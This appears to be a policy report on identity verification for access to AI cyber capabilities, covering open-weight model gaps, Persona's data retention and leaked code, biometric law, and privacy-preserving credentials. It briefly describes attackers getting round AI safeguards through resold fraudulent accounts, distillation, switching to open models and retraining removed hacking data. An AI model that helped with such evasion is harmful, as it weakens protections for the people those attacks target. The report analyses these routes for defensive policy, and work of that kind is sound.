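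Nobody has measured *s*, and the evidence is mixed. The Korean attacker mainly used a Chinese model, and DeepSeek generally publishes its models' weights. Yet the criminals and spies in Anthropic's September report were still using Claude in 2026, though Anthropic might detect and ban them. They would have had little reason to take that risk if free models served them equally well. But this evidence is biased, because Anthropic sees only the attackers who use Claude.

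Some attackers combine models from different companies. The security company Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state-sponsored campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to execute commands. The attackers may have chosen Claude Code because Anthropic's model was better at executing commands, or only because the software was convenient.

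Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August. This result would be expected if restrictions on the strongest models work, but it is weak evidence that vetting itself works. Few people outside Project Glasswing could use Mythos before October, Fable's safeguards apply to everyone, and Anthropic's report would not include misuse it failed to detect.

### How far behind are open models?

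The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. A year later, the best open-weight models are still some months behind. These estimates measure general ability, so the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller.

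Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the current leader among open-weight models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. To make the model less useful to attackers, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

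Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from its general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so others can now train the model on the material the company left out. The rise in test score from 33 to 81 percent in one generation suggests that *s* can grow quickly even when the developer is trying to hold it down, although a test score doesn't measure real damage.

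The value of *s* also depends on the capability. It is close to 1 for finding common weaknesses in websites, which free tools already do well, and probably much lower for finding new flaws in a hardened operating system. Vetting helps most with capabilities that open models don't yet have.

### What is a delay of months worth?

Supporters of restricted access can accept all of this and still argue that delaying attackers is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems. This was Anthropic's original argument for Project Glasswing. Withholding the model from everyone would also delay attackers, but it would give defenders no head start. Vetting lets some defenders use the model while most attackers wait.

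How much defenders gain from delaying attackers' access depends on how fast they repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and an equally capable open model will appear six months later. If defenders repair 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month, about 380 are left when attackers get the open model. If they repair 2 percent a month, about 890 are left, and the delay has done little more than postpone the attacks.

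Both rates are plausible, for different kinds of software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux fixed more than a thousand in a month. Mozilla likewise repaired everything it found in version 150 of Firefox. Volunteer maintainers were slower, and had patched about one in eight of Anthropic's open-source reports after roughly seven months. That is about 2 percent a month if all the reports had arrived at the start, but the true rate is higher because Anthropic sent them over time.

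Organisations also have to install patches on the machines that need them. Many of those that attackers broke into in the autumn of 2026 had neglected known weaknesses. The NCSC says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and a bank can test its loan brokers' website without Mythos. A delay helps organisations that neglected known weaknesses only if they use it to do work they could have done years ago.

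The time available may also be getting shorter. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute has built for hacking tests, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

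Verification might itself lengthen the delay. Some developers improve their models by distillation, training them on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have done this with Claude through resellers' fraudulent accounts, and that one of them, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Distillation requires many requests, so identity checks that make bulk accounts expensive would hinder it more than they would hinder a single break-in. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and the extra time could be short because developers of open models also make their own advances.

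The argument from delay is convincing for software whose owners can find and fix flaws quickly, such as browsers and operating systems. It is weak for neglected systems like those in the Korean case, which a free tool could exploit before the delay ended.

### What does the record of banking show?

Banks have been checking their customers for decades, and the results look discouraging. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), financial crime researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the world's anti-money-laundering rules have an impact of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals.

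One reason is that firms apply the rules unevenly. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to set up untraceable companies. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that sell this service, in 182 countries. Nearly half the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. A money launderer can keep asking until a careless firm replies, and an attacker can keep trying AI companies until one doesn't check.

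Pol's estimate is nevertheless a poor guide to how many attackers an AI company would stop. It compares the money that authorities intercept with the total that criminals make, and both figures are uncertain, especially the total. It also measures deterrence poorly, because a crime that someone abandons for fear of the checks leaves no money to seize. And the rules he assessed cover much more than identity checks.

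One bank can transfer a criminal's money about as well as another, so a criminal who is refused mainly has the trouble of finding a new bank. AI models differ more in ability, so an attacker who is denied the best one has to settle for something worse, at least for some months. An AI company can also block a dangerous answer before the user sees it, whereas a bank may not recognise a payment as criminal until long after the money has gone.

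Other differences suggest that verification could work less well for AI companies than for banks. AI companies' checks are mostly voluntary and vary between companies. Criminals who avoid banks have to move and hide large amounts of cash, which is slow and risky, while attackers who avoid hosted models can download an open-weight model such as Kimi.

Banks can count the customers they have checked and governments can count the money they have seized, but neither number measures how much crime the checks prevented. AI companies could learn more about whether verification works by recording how often they later ban approved accounts for misuse, and whether attackers they turn away reappear on resold accounts or open models.

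## What do users give up when they are verified?

An identity check can reduce users' privacy in three ways. Thieves may steal the documents users submit, and the AI company can link users' legal names to everything they ask and keep monitoring what they do. Deleting a passport scan protects against theft, but the user's name may stay linked to the account.

### From passport photo to result

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks. When the software tester from the opening example applies to Anthropic, Persona receives her passport photograph and selfie. Persona may also collect her IP address, details of her device and browser, and a rough location inferred from the IP address, according to its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026).

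Persona's software then measures the geometry of the face in each picture. It compares these measurements, known as face templates, to check whether the passport belongs to the person holding it.

Persona may also check her details against government databases, national identity registries, credit bureaus, utility companies, mobile networks and postal records. The sources vary by country, and Persona's client decides which checks to run. Persona says it never tells these sources the purpose of the check, so a credit bureau shouldn't learn that she wants to use Claude for security work. But she may have to authorise her mobile operator to share account and device information for as long as she remains the client's customer, which could be for years after the check.

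Finally, Persona sends its client a result. According to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, this may be a status such as "verified" with supporting information, and the client can usually see what the user submitted. Anthropic says its staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but that it doesn't copy or store the images.

OpenAI receives less when it checks only a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but not the ID document or selfie, and users can cover the ID number before photographing the document.

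Anthropic is legally the "data controller" and sets the rules for the data, which Persona follows as a "processor". If the tester wants her passport scan deleted, Persona will generally refer her to Anthropic.

### How long do the copies last?

| Data | Who holds it | For how long | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie from Anthropic's identity check | Persona, with access for Anthropic | Anthropic sets a limit but gives no figure in its help article | Confirming identity, preventing fraud, meeting legal and safety obligations |
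| ID and selfie from OpenAI's identity check | Persona | Up to one year | Confirming eligibility, compliance and security |
| ID and selfie from OpenAI's age check | Persona | Up to seven days | Deciding whether teenage protections apply |
| Face templates from identity checks | Persona | Until the check ends, or up to three years if the client wishes | Comparing faces, investigating fraud |
| Result of the check | The AI company | No fixed period | Deciding access, enforcing rules |
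| Prompts and answers on consumer accounts | The AI company | Usually up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions | Running the service, detecting misuse, and training if the user's settings allow it |

Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, gave the one-year figure in an email exchange that vmfunc, a security researcher who had investigated the company, published in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026). Song said that Persona lets no client keep data for more than three years, and that OpenAI's limit was one year.

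Developers had complained about retention since OpenAI introduced its check in 2025. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer argued that Persona stored documents indefinitely and that OpenAI could retrieve them at any time. Persona's technical documentation describes how clients can retrieve a submitted ID. But the developer inferred indefinite storage from a privacy policy that set a time limit for face scans and none for documents, and that inference conflicts with Song's later account.

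Persona's clients choose very different retention periods. Cash App's *Biometric Privacy Policy* says that Persona keeps Cash App customers' biometric data for 14 days. A company may need to keep records for longer to hear an appeal or investigate a forged document. OpenAI allows only one verified account per person, so it or Persona must also keep some record of everyone who has passed, though that record could contain much less than a picture of their passport.

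### When stored documents leak

In 2025, hackers breached a contractor for the chat service Discord and exposed about 70,000 government-issued IDs. Kolas (2026) reports in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that the IDs came from users appealing automated age estimates that had wrongly marked them as possible minors. Without those errors, these users would not have had to show Discord an ID.

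A much larger leak became public in September 2026, when a dark-web service listed 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. According to reports, the scans came from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that mostly checks IDs in person and in shops. The company acknowledged that an outsider may have accessed or copied customer information in its cloud storage.

Both leaks involved the kind of document Persona collects, though neither came from Persona. People can replace a leaked licence, but criminals may still use the old details to impersonate them. A stolen face template could stay useful to criminals for much longer, because people can't replace their faces.

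Retention matters because a document can leak only while someone is storing it. Suppose a store of IDs has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, and each person affected loses $200 on average. The expected cost per person is then about $6 if the company keeps IDs for three years, $2 for one year and 4 cents for seven days. The earlier example of a million applicants assumed a privacy cost of $1 each, and vetting was better than open access if each malicious user would do more than about $31,600 of harm. With leaks as the only privacy cost, that threshold would be about $84,200 if the company kept IDs for three years, $42,100 for one year and $21,500 for seven days. These numbers are invented, but a company can strengthen the case for its own checks by deleting documents sooner.

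### What the exposed Persona code revealed

On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers announced that they had found 2,456 readable source files at a Persona web address intended for government work. L33tz reported in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the code could run 269 kinds of check, including comparisons of selfies with photographs of politicians and people on watchlists. The code also let operators file reports of suspicious activity with American and Canadian financial authorities.

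Persona confirmed the files were genuine. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), blamed an unclear company policy and said the team had taken the site down within half an hour of learning about it. He also said the files held no customer data, and that anyone who uses Persona downloads the same code in a less readable form.

The researchers' most serious allegation, as DL News reported it, was that Persona sends information from OpenAI users' checks directly to government agencies. The code shows that Persona built a tool for filing reports, but not that anyone used it on OpenAI's customers. Song replied that no data Persona processes for OpenAI goes to the authorities in this way, and that banks use the tool with their own filing credentials. vmfunc published Song's answers in full in a follow-up and marked them as unverified.

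The researchers also found a Persona address containing "openai-watchlistdb". Public security-certificate records show that it had existed since November 2023, long before OpenAI asked developers for identity documents. L33tz reported that the researchers suspected OpenAI of using it to build a watchlist of its own users. According to Song, the service only compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, and stores nothing. Biometric Update had already reported in 2025 that OpenAI used Persona for sanctions screening, which supports his account of the purpose, but outsiders can't check whether the service stores anything.

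Song disclosed that, across Persona's clients, more than 99 percent of matches with sanctions lists and lists of political figures are false, and that 20 watchlist entries cause over 40 percent of the false matches. An innocent person who shares a name with one of those entries may therefore face suspicion at one company after another.

Discord ended its trial of Persona that week. By vmfunc's count, Song had fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and left nine unanswered, including whether Persona had assessed its compliance with Illinois's biometric law.

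### A name attached to every question

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Cyber Access* describes the identity check in OpenAI's cyber programme as connecting a real-world person to a ChatGPT account. This connection is part of verification's appeal to AI companies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking" among the benefits Anthropic can expect.

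Persona holds the tester's passport scan and Anthropic holds her chats, so a thief who breaks into one company doesn't automatically get both. Anthropic can still link the two, because its staff can open her Persona record. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) notes that Anthropic detaches flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. On a verified account, this can lead to a passport and not just an email address.

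Chatbot records can reveal more about a person than bank records. This is one answer to supporters of KYC, who can fairly ask why chatbots should be different when banks also link names to sensitive records. A bank's records may show that a customer paid a clinic, while a chatbot's may include the customer's symptoms, their fears about the diagnosis and a draft of the message telling their family. Payments also record things people have done, whereas prompts include ideas they considered and dropped, and questions they asked for a novel or out of curiosity, which a later reader could easily mistake for plans.

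A bank needs to know who owns the money it holds, but a chatbot can explain a tax form or a line of code without knowing who is asking. A developer in the OpenAI thread recalled going through this kind of identity check only twice before, to see sensitive tax records and to send a large transfer from abroad. Both checks protected the developer's own money or data. A check on an AI user mostly protects other people, so the user gives up privacy without getting the same benefit.

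Users can delete a chat, which gives them a kind of control they don't have over a bank's record of their payments. Paying subscribers have usually given the AI company a card that investigators could trace, and many people reveal their names in their chats. Verification makes the most difference to people who use a free account with an email address that doesn't identify them.

Verification can also reveal more than a user intends. If a security tester uses her personal subscription to apply for the vetted access she needs for work, her legal name also becomes connected to her questions about her health or her marriage. A separate work account would reduce the problem.

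Lawyers may also want those chats. PPC Land reports that the US Department of Justice argued in February 2026 that conversations with Claude don't have the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer, partly because of Anthropic's data practices. If courts accept that argument, the other side may be able to use a person's chats about preparing their defence as evidence against them.

### Monitoring after the check

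AI companies also monitor people they haven't verified. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026), the company may monitor any content on its consumer services to prevent misuse. It may also keep data from a banned account after the user asks the company to delete it. Employers can read chats on business accounts they administer.

Verification makes it easier for the consequences of this monitoring to follow a person. A user whose anonymous account triggers a false alarm can open another. If the user is verified, the company can recognise them when they return and may still suspect them. This ability to recognise people keeps out banned attackers, but it can also prolong a mistake about an innocent user.

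Showing a document can sometimes reduce monitoring. OpenAI estimates whether users are under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT, but it stops once a user has verified their age. Someone who dislikes software guessing their age from their conversations may prefer to show a document, which Persona deletes within a week.

Applicants to the security programmes are still monitored after they show their documents, because no document can prove how a tester will behave later.

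### Do people ask less when they are identified?

No published study appears to have measured whether people ask a chatbot different questions after verifying their identity. The closest evidence comes from search engines, Wikipedia and South Korean discussion sites.

Much of the research on how surveillance affects what people read and search for concerns June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least 20 percent afterward. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in 11 countries searched Google less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched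 less for personally sensitive terms.

These studies suggest that people avoid lawful reading when they think someone is watching. But waning public interest in terrorism could explain part of the Wikipedia result, and a scandal about government spying may frighten people more than a company's request for ID.

From 2007, a South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Daegon Cho's *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011) found that participation in online discussion fell at first but not in the long run, and that abusive language decreased. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from a Korean internet company, and the following year the country's Constitutional Court struck the law down.

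The Korean result gives some reason to expect that people will get used to verification, but public comments differ from private questions. Someone asking Claude about an illness has no audience to embarrass them, but they may reveal much more than they would in a comment and so have more reason to hold back. People such as journalists and activists could hold back the most, because they may fear that a government will one day request the records.

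A company can't easily use verification to deter criminals without also worrying lawful users. A security researcher studying ransomware, for example, may avoid asking a lawful question because it would look suspicious in a log.

Some people refuse the check. In the OpenAI thread, several developers said they would rather give up GPT-5 or use another company's model. Forrester expects some users to move to services that don't require ID, or to run models themselves. A complaints thread attracts people who object strongly, so it can't show how common refusal is.

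### Anthropic's checks on ordinary accounts

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, including people who had not applied for any security programme. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity suggested fraud or abuse.

In June, Anthropic published a privacy policy, effective from 8 July, that added ID documents, selfies and face templates to the data it may collect. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) says the changes cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans. After users objected, a spokesperson referred TechCrunch (2026) to a post by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said the change affected a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. Anthropic wouldn't say how many. SC Media's *Anthropic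 updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) says the change was made so that Anthropic can let these users appeal instead of suspending them outright.

This is a reasonable defence if Anthropic would have suspended the same accounts anyway, because users are better off appealing with a passport than having no appeal. It is weaker if having the check available leads the company to flag more people. A "small subset" can also be a lot of people, since 0.1 percent of a service with 100 million users would be 100,000.

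The company's wording is also broader than Shihipar's description. The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic tells users it may ask for ID during "routine platform integrity checks", and the help article adds that it may ask when they try to use certain capabilities. Anthropic may now use the checks as narrowly as Shihipar describes, but it could expand them considerably without changing this wording.

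It's also unclear how much a passport helps someone appeal. It can show that a user is an adult or is not the person the company banned last month, but not that a suspicious conversation was innocent. Even after a user passes the check, Anthropic may still ban them for being under 18, signing up from a country it doesn't serve, or breaking its rules.

### Is consent to a face scan free?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. This includes a face template made to match a person with their passport, but not normally an ordinary photograph. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, and the most relevant here is the person's explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, which means the person can refuse without negative consequences.

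Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's policy as describing the data it collects "if you choose to do so". Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that the policy leaves out what happens to people who decline. PPC Land also found that Anthropic lists legal grounds other than consent for fraud prevention, including its legitimate interests. These grounds can justify handling a name or an address, but legitimate interests aren't among the GDPR's exceptions for biometric data, so the face scan probably still depends on consent.

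The objection is strongest for flagged users, who aren't very free to refuse if refusing means losing an account with years of work in it. Anthropic has a better argument in the case of the tester who wants extra capabilities, because she can refuse and keep what she has. OpenAI similarly tells people who fail its organisation check that they can keep their existing access. A regulator might still ask whether the company needs a face scan to grant the extra access.

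A commenter in the OpenAI thread suggested that companies offer an equivalent route without biometrics, such as review by a person. That would make consent more convincing. OpenAI does something similar for age checks by letting people who can't take a selfie use an ID instead. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions to its identity check.

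### Biometric law in the United States

The strictest American law on biometric data is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company that collects people's face geometry must tell them in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the data, get their written consent, and publish a deletion schedule. It must delete the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

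Persona's three-year maximum matches the outer limit in that law. But if the only purpose is to confirm that a selfie matches a passport, the company achieves it within minutes. A client that wants to keep face templates for a year would need another disclosed purpose, such as investigating fraud.

Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, residents can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The Illinois law exempts financial institutions that federal privacy rules already cover, so an AI company may face stricter limits on face scans than the banks whose methods it has borrowed.

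Persona's terms make the law harder to use. US residents who go through a check agree not to join a class action against the company. The waiver specifically mentions facial scans and extends to some claims against Persona's clients. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 on their own, so if courts enforce the waiver, Persona faces less legal risk when it breaks the law.

### When can the authorities get the records?

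OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows American authorities to get information other than content with a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, but requires a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and answers. OpenAI may disclose either without legal process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI normally notifies the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances. Authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain the necessary legal documents.

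Users in most of Europe deal with OpenAI's Irish company, which generally requires an order authorised by an Irish judge. Police elsewhere usually have to go through their governments.

A verified name presumably counts as non-content information, so investigators could get it with a subpoena. This helps them most when they already have the incriminating text, for example from a victim's computer, and only need to know who wrote it. Without verification, the subpoena might produce a false name and a disposable email address. An official trying to identify a whistleblower could use a subpoena in the same way.

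Investigators can also approach Persona, which says it may disclose face scans under a warrant or subpoena. Song didn't answer vmfunc's question about whether police can get the records of people who fail a check, and so give up their documents without gaining access.

These rules apply when the authorities ask for data. OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the company to share user data with governments or "industry peers" on its own initiative, where the law permits, if it decides at its sole discretion that someone has broken its terms. A company that discovers an attack in progress needs some freedom to warn others, but this wording also covers minor violations.

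Anthropic's main defence is that it says it collects only the verification data it needs, and won't train models on it or share it for marketing. These commitments are valuable, and keeping the images off its own systems reduces the damage a break-in at Anthropic could do. But the permitted purposes include "legal and safety obligations", which could cover a lot, and Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Users have to trust both companies to interpret these purposes narrowly. They would have more reason to do so if Anthropic published how long Persona keeps images of their passports and how many people Anthropic has asked for a passport.

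## Can users be vetted while revealing less?

An AI company that vets someone today usually learns their name and keeps a record of what they ask, but it may need neither. It needs to know only that an applicant is a qualified tester to decide on access, and noticing an attack in progress doesn't always require its staff to read the tester's prompts. For decades, cryptographers have had good ways to let people prove they are qualified without revealing who they are, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to use them in their cyber schemes. Catching misuse without having staff read prompts is a newer problem, and both companies began offering partial solutions to business customers in the second half of 2026.

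### Signing a certificate without seeing it

Suppose a professional body certifies a freelance penetration tester, and she wants to prove this to an AI company without giving her name. The body could give her a random number, called a token, and a digital signature, a second number that only the body can produce but anyone can check. She would show the company both numbers instead of her name, but if the body recorded who received each token, the company could ask it whose token she used.

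The cryptographer David Chaum solved this problem in 1982 with the blind signature, which lets the body sign the token without seeing it. In this example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The body's public key is the exponent 3 and its private key is the exponent 7. Raising a number to one power and then the other gives the original number back.

1. The tester's phone picks a token, 5, and a random "blinding" number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the body.
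2. The body confirms that she passed its exam. It raises 7 to its private power, gets 28, and sends that back.
3. Her phone divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the body's signature on 5.
4. She shows the AI company 5 and 14. The company cubes 14, gets 2,744, and finds that the remainder is 5, so the signature is genuine.

The body has seen only 7 and 28, and the company only 5 and 14. They can't match the two pairs even if they pool their records, because for any token she might have used, there is a blinding number that would have turned it into 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the private exponent from the public one. Real schemes also scramble the token before signing it, to prevent forgeries.

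A blind token proves only that the body signed it, so the body needs a separate key for each kind of certificate. If the tester uses the same token twice, the company can also tell that the two visits came from the same person.

### Proving facts about a hidden certificate

Anonymous credentials, which Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya made practical in 2001, overcome both limits. The body signs a set of facts, such as the type of certificate and its expiry date, along with a secret number stored only on the tester's phone. The phone then sends the company a zero-knowledge proof instead of the signature itself. This proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

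One of the simplest such proofs, from Claus Schnorr, shows that someone knows a secret number *x*. Everyone knows a base *g* and the value *y* = *g*ˣ, calculated in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *y*.

1. The phone picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ.
2. The company replies with a random challenge, *c*.
3. The phone sends *s* = *k* + *cx*.
4. The company checks that *g*ˢ equals *t* × *y*ᶜ.

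A cheat who doesn't know *x* could prepare an answer to one guessed challenge, but would almost certainly guess wrong. The company learns nothing about *x*, because the random *k* masks it. Anyone could fake a record of this exchange by choosing *c* and *s* first and then calculating a matching *t*, so the record can't contain any information about *x*, and the exchange convinces only the party that chose the challenge. Cryptographers have extended the technique to longer statements, such as "this body signed a credential that contains my secret number, certifies offensive testing and expires after today".

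### The tester and the AI company

The tester takes her exam under her own name, and the body puts a signed credential on her phone. When she applies to the AI company, her phone proves that statement. It also calculates a pseudonym by raising a number derived from the company's name to the power *x*. She has the same pseudonym every time she visits that company but a different one at any other, and nobody can tell that the two pseudonyms share an *x*. The company opens an account under the pseudonym.

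| | What they learn | What the credential hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Professional body | Her name, her exam result, the date it issued the credential | Where and when she uses it |
| AI company | That the account holder has a valid certificate, her pseudonym, whatever she types | Her name |
| Both, pooling their records | A list of certified testers and a list of pseudonyms | Which tester has which pseudonym |

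How well she can hide depends on how many people hold the same credential. If the body has certified 4,000 testers (an invented figure), the colluding pair can tell only that she is one of those 4,000. If certificates last a year and she reveals her exact expiry date, they can narrow that to about 11 people, so her phone proves only that the certificate hasn't expired.

The credential also can't hide identifying information that she reveals elsewhere. Her payment card carries her name, her internet connection has an IP address, and a prompt about a client's network may identify both her and the client. To offer anonymous access, an AI company would have to change how it takes payment as well as how it checks certificates. Strong login would be less of an obstacle. The security keys that OpenAI requires create a different login credential for each website, so they can protect a pseudonymous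 account as well as a named one.

Lending is a harder problem. The proof shows only that someone holds the tester's phone, and the company can't ask for a selfie to check that it's her without undoing the anonymity. The body could stop her from copying the secret by requiring a phone whose security chip won't release it, but she could still rent out the phone or produce proofs for someone else.

### Personhood credentials and the EU's age app

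In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which use this kind of pseudonym. An issuer gives each person only one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company decides who counts as a person. Someone might then hold a few credentials, so the limit would be weaker, but it would still stop one person from opening 20,000 accounts.

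For dual-use capabilities, a personhood credential would work best combined with a professional one. The personhood credential stops a banned tester from returning under a new pseudonym, and the professional one shows that a tester is qualified. If both contain the same secret number, the tester's phone can prove that they belong to the same person.

The European Union has tried a simpler version for checking age. According to Kolas, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen introduced an app that gives websites cryptographic proof that a user is old enough and reveals nothing else. To set it up, the user has to show a government ID or something similar. Kolas objects that this first check leaves a "goldmine for hackers," no matter how much the later proofs conceal. He adds that Paul Moore, a security consultant, claimed to have hacked a public version of the app in less than two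 minutes.

Moore's claim is a warning about software, which can be insecure even if its mathematics is sound. The objection about the first check is more fundamental, since every credential in this section starts with someone establishing who the holder is. How much it matters depends on who does the checking. A passport office or an exam board creates little new risk by issuing a credential, because it already has the person's details, whereas a new contractor that collects passport scans for the purpose creates a new target for thieves.

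Even then, a credential can reduce the number of stored copies of a passport. With the invented figures used earlier (a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak and a $200 loss), a person who shows a passport to five companies that each keep a copy for a year faces an expected loss of about $10. If one issuer checks the passport and the five companies accept its credential, the expected loss falls to $2. But one large store is a more attractive target than five small ones, so its yearly chance of a leak may be higher than 1 percent.

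### Anonymity makes bans and tracing harder

If the tester used a fresh blind token for every request, the company couldn't tell that any two requests came from the same person, so it couldn't ban her or notice that she was splitting an attack into harmless-looking questions. Of the four ways verification reduces misuse, only exclusion would still fully work, because deterrence, attribution and keeping banned users out all need some lasting link between a person and what they did.

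Cryptographers have proposed several compromises, each of which restores part of that link and asks people to trust someone new.

| Design | Can the company ban someone? | Can anyone trace them? | Who must behave well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens | No | No | The issuer, in deciding who qualifies |
| One pseudonym per service | Yes, from its own service | No | The issuer, in giving each person only one credential |
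| Shared revocation list | Yes, from every service that uses the list | No | Everyone who can add to the list |
| Name held by a third party | Yes | Yes, under set conditions | The third party |

If each user has one pseudonym per service, an AI company can still do most of what it does day to day, such as monitoring the account, comparing today's requests with last month's, and closing the account for good. The weak point is the issuer. A corrupt issuer could create a thousand fake testers, and outsiders would struggle to notice because nobody can link pseudonyms to people.

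Revocation lists extend a ban beyond one company. A tester's phone can prove in zero knowledge that her credential isn't on the list, so she doesn't have to show a serial number everywhere, which would make her easy to track. This works when the professional body expels a member it knows by name, but an AI company that catches a pseudonymous attacker has no name to report.

Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2007, called blacklistable anonymous credentials. Each login leaves a tag, which the phone calculates from its secret number and a random number. If a login leads to abuse, the company adds its tag to a list, and everyone who logs in after that has to prove that none of the listed tags came from their secret number. The attacker can't prove this, so he is locked out without anyone learning who he is. The proofs take longer as the list grows, and a company could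 list someone out of spite. A shared list would also spread mistakes along with warnings, like the shared registry proposed for biology.

Neither kind of list helps the police identify an attacker. To make that possible, the tester's phone can encrypt her name so that only a third party can read it, and prove to the AI company that the encrypted name is the one the professional body signed. The company stores the encrypted name. After an attack, it takes the evidence to the third party, which decides whether to reveal the name.

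This keeps most of the deterrent effect of a passport check, but it only works if the third party can resist hackers and officials hunting for a whistleblower, and still respond quickly when an attack is under way. The key can be split among a court, a privacy regulator and the professional body, so that two of them must act together to reveal a name. No single holder could then abuse the power, and a thief would have to break into two of them. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance that at least two are broken into is about 0.03 percent.

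Individuals can join Anthropic's lowest cyber tier. For them, a professional credential with one pseudonym per service and the holder's name in escrow would probably preserve most of the protection of the present check. It would add little privacy in the higher tiers, because only organisations can apply for those and a testing firm that advertises its services has already made its name public. It would also not help testers without a certificate, who currently rely on a public profile or published research that identifies them.

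### Do AI companies accept digital ID?

In June 2026, Anthropic still refused digital and mobile IDs for identity checks, although it accepted a digital attribute from Yoti's app as proof of age.

Accepting mobile driving licences would be a modest improvement. A licence that follows the international standard lets the holder share some fields and withhold others, and the issuer signs the data, which makes it harder to forge than a photograph of a card. Persona would not store a passport scan. But a company that wants a legal name would still ask for it. The phone also normally presents the same signature each time, unless the issuer supplies a batch of copies with different signatures, so an issuer and a website that pooled their records could identify the holder.

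A cruder kind of pseudonym is already in use. Anthropic suggests that developers who build products on Claude send it an ID for each user, hashed with a cryptographic function that turns it into a string that is hard to reverse. Anthropic can then tell which user is breaking its rules, but only the developer knows who that person is. This optional practice is the third-party arrangement with simpler cryptography. A developer can easily do it badly, for example by hashing email addresses with a standard function, since anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

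### Why companies want to keep prompts

A tester's prompts may be more sensitive than her name, and they stay visible even when her name is hidden. Under Anthropic's older zero-data-retention (ZDR) arrangements, automated filters check each request separately, and the company then discards the text. It keeps only the filters' results, which it uses to enforce its rules.

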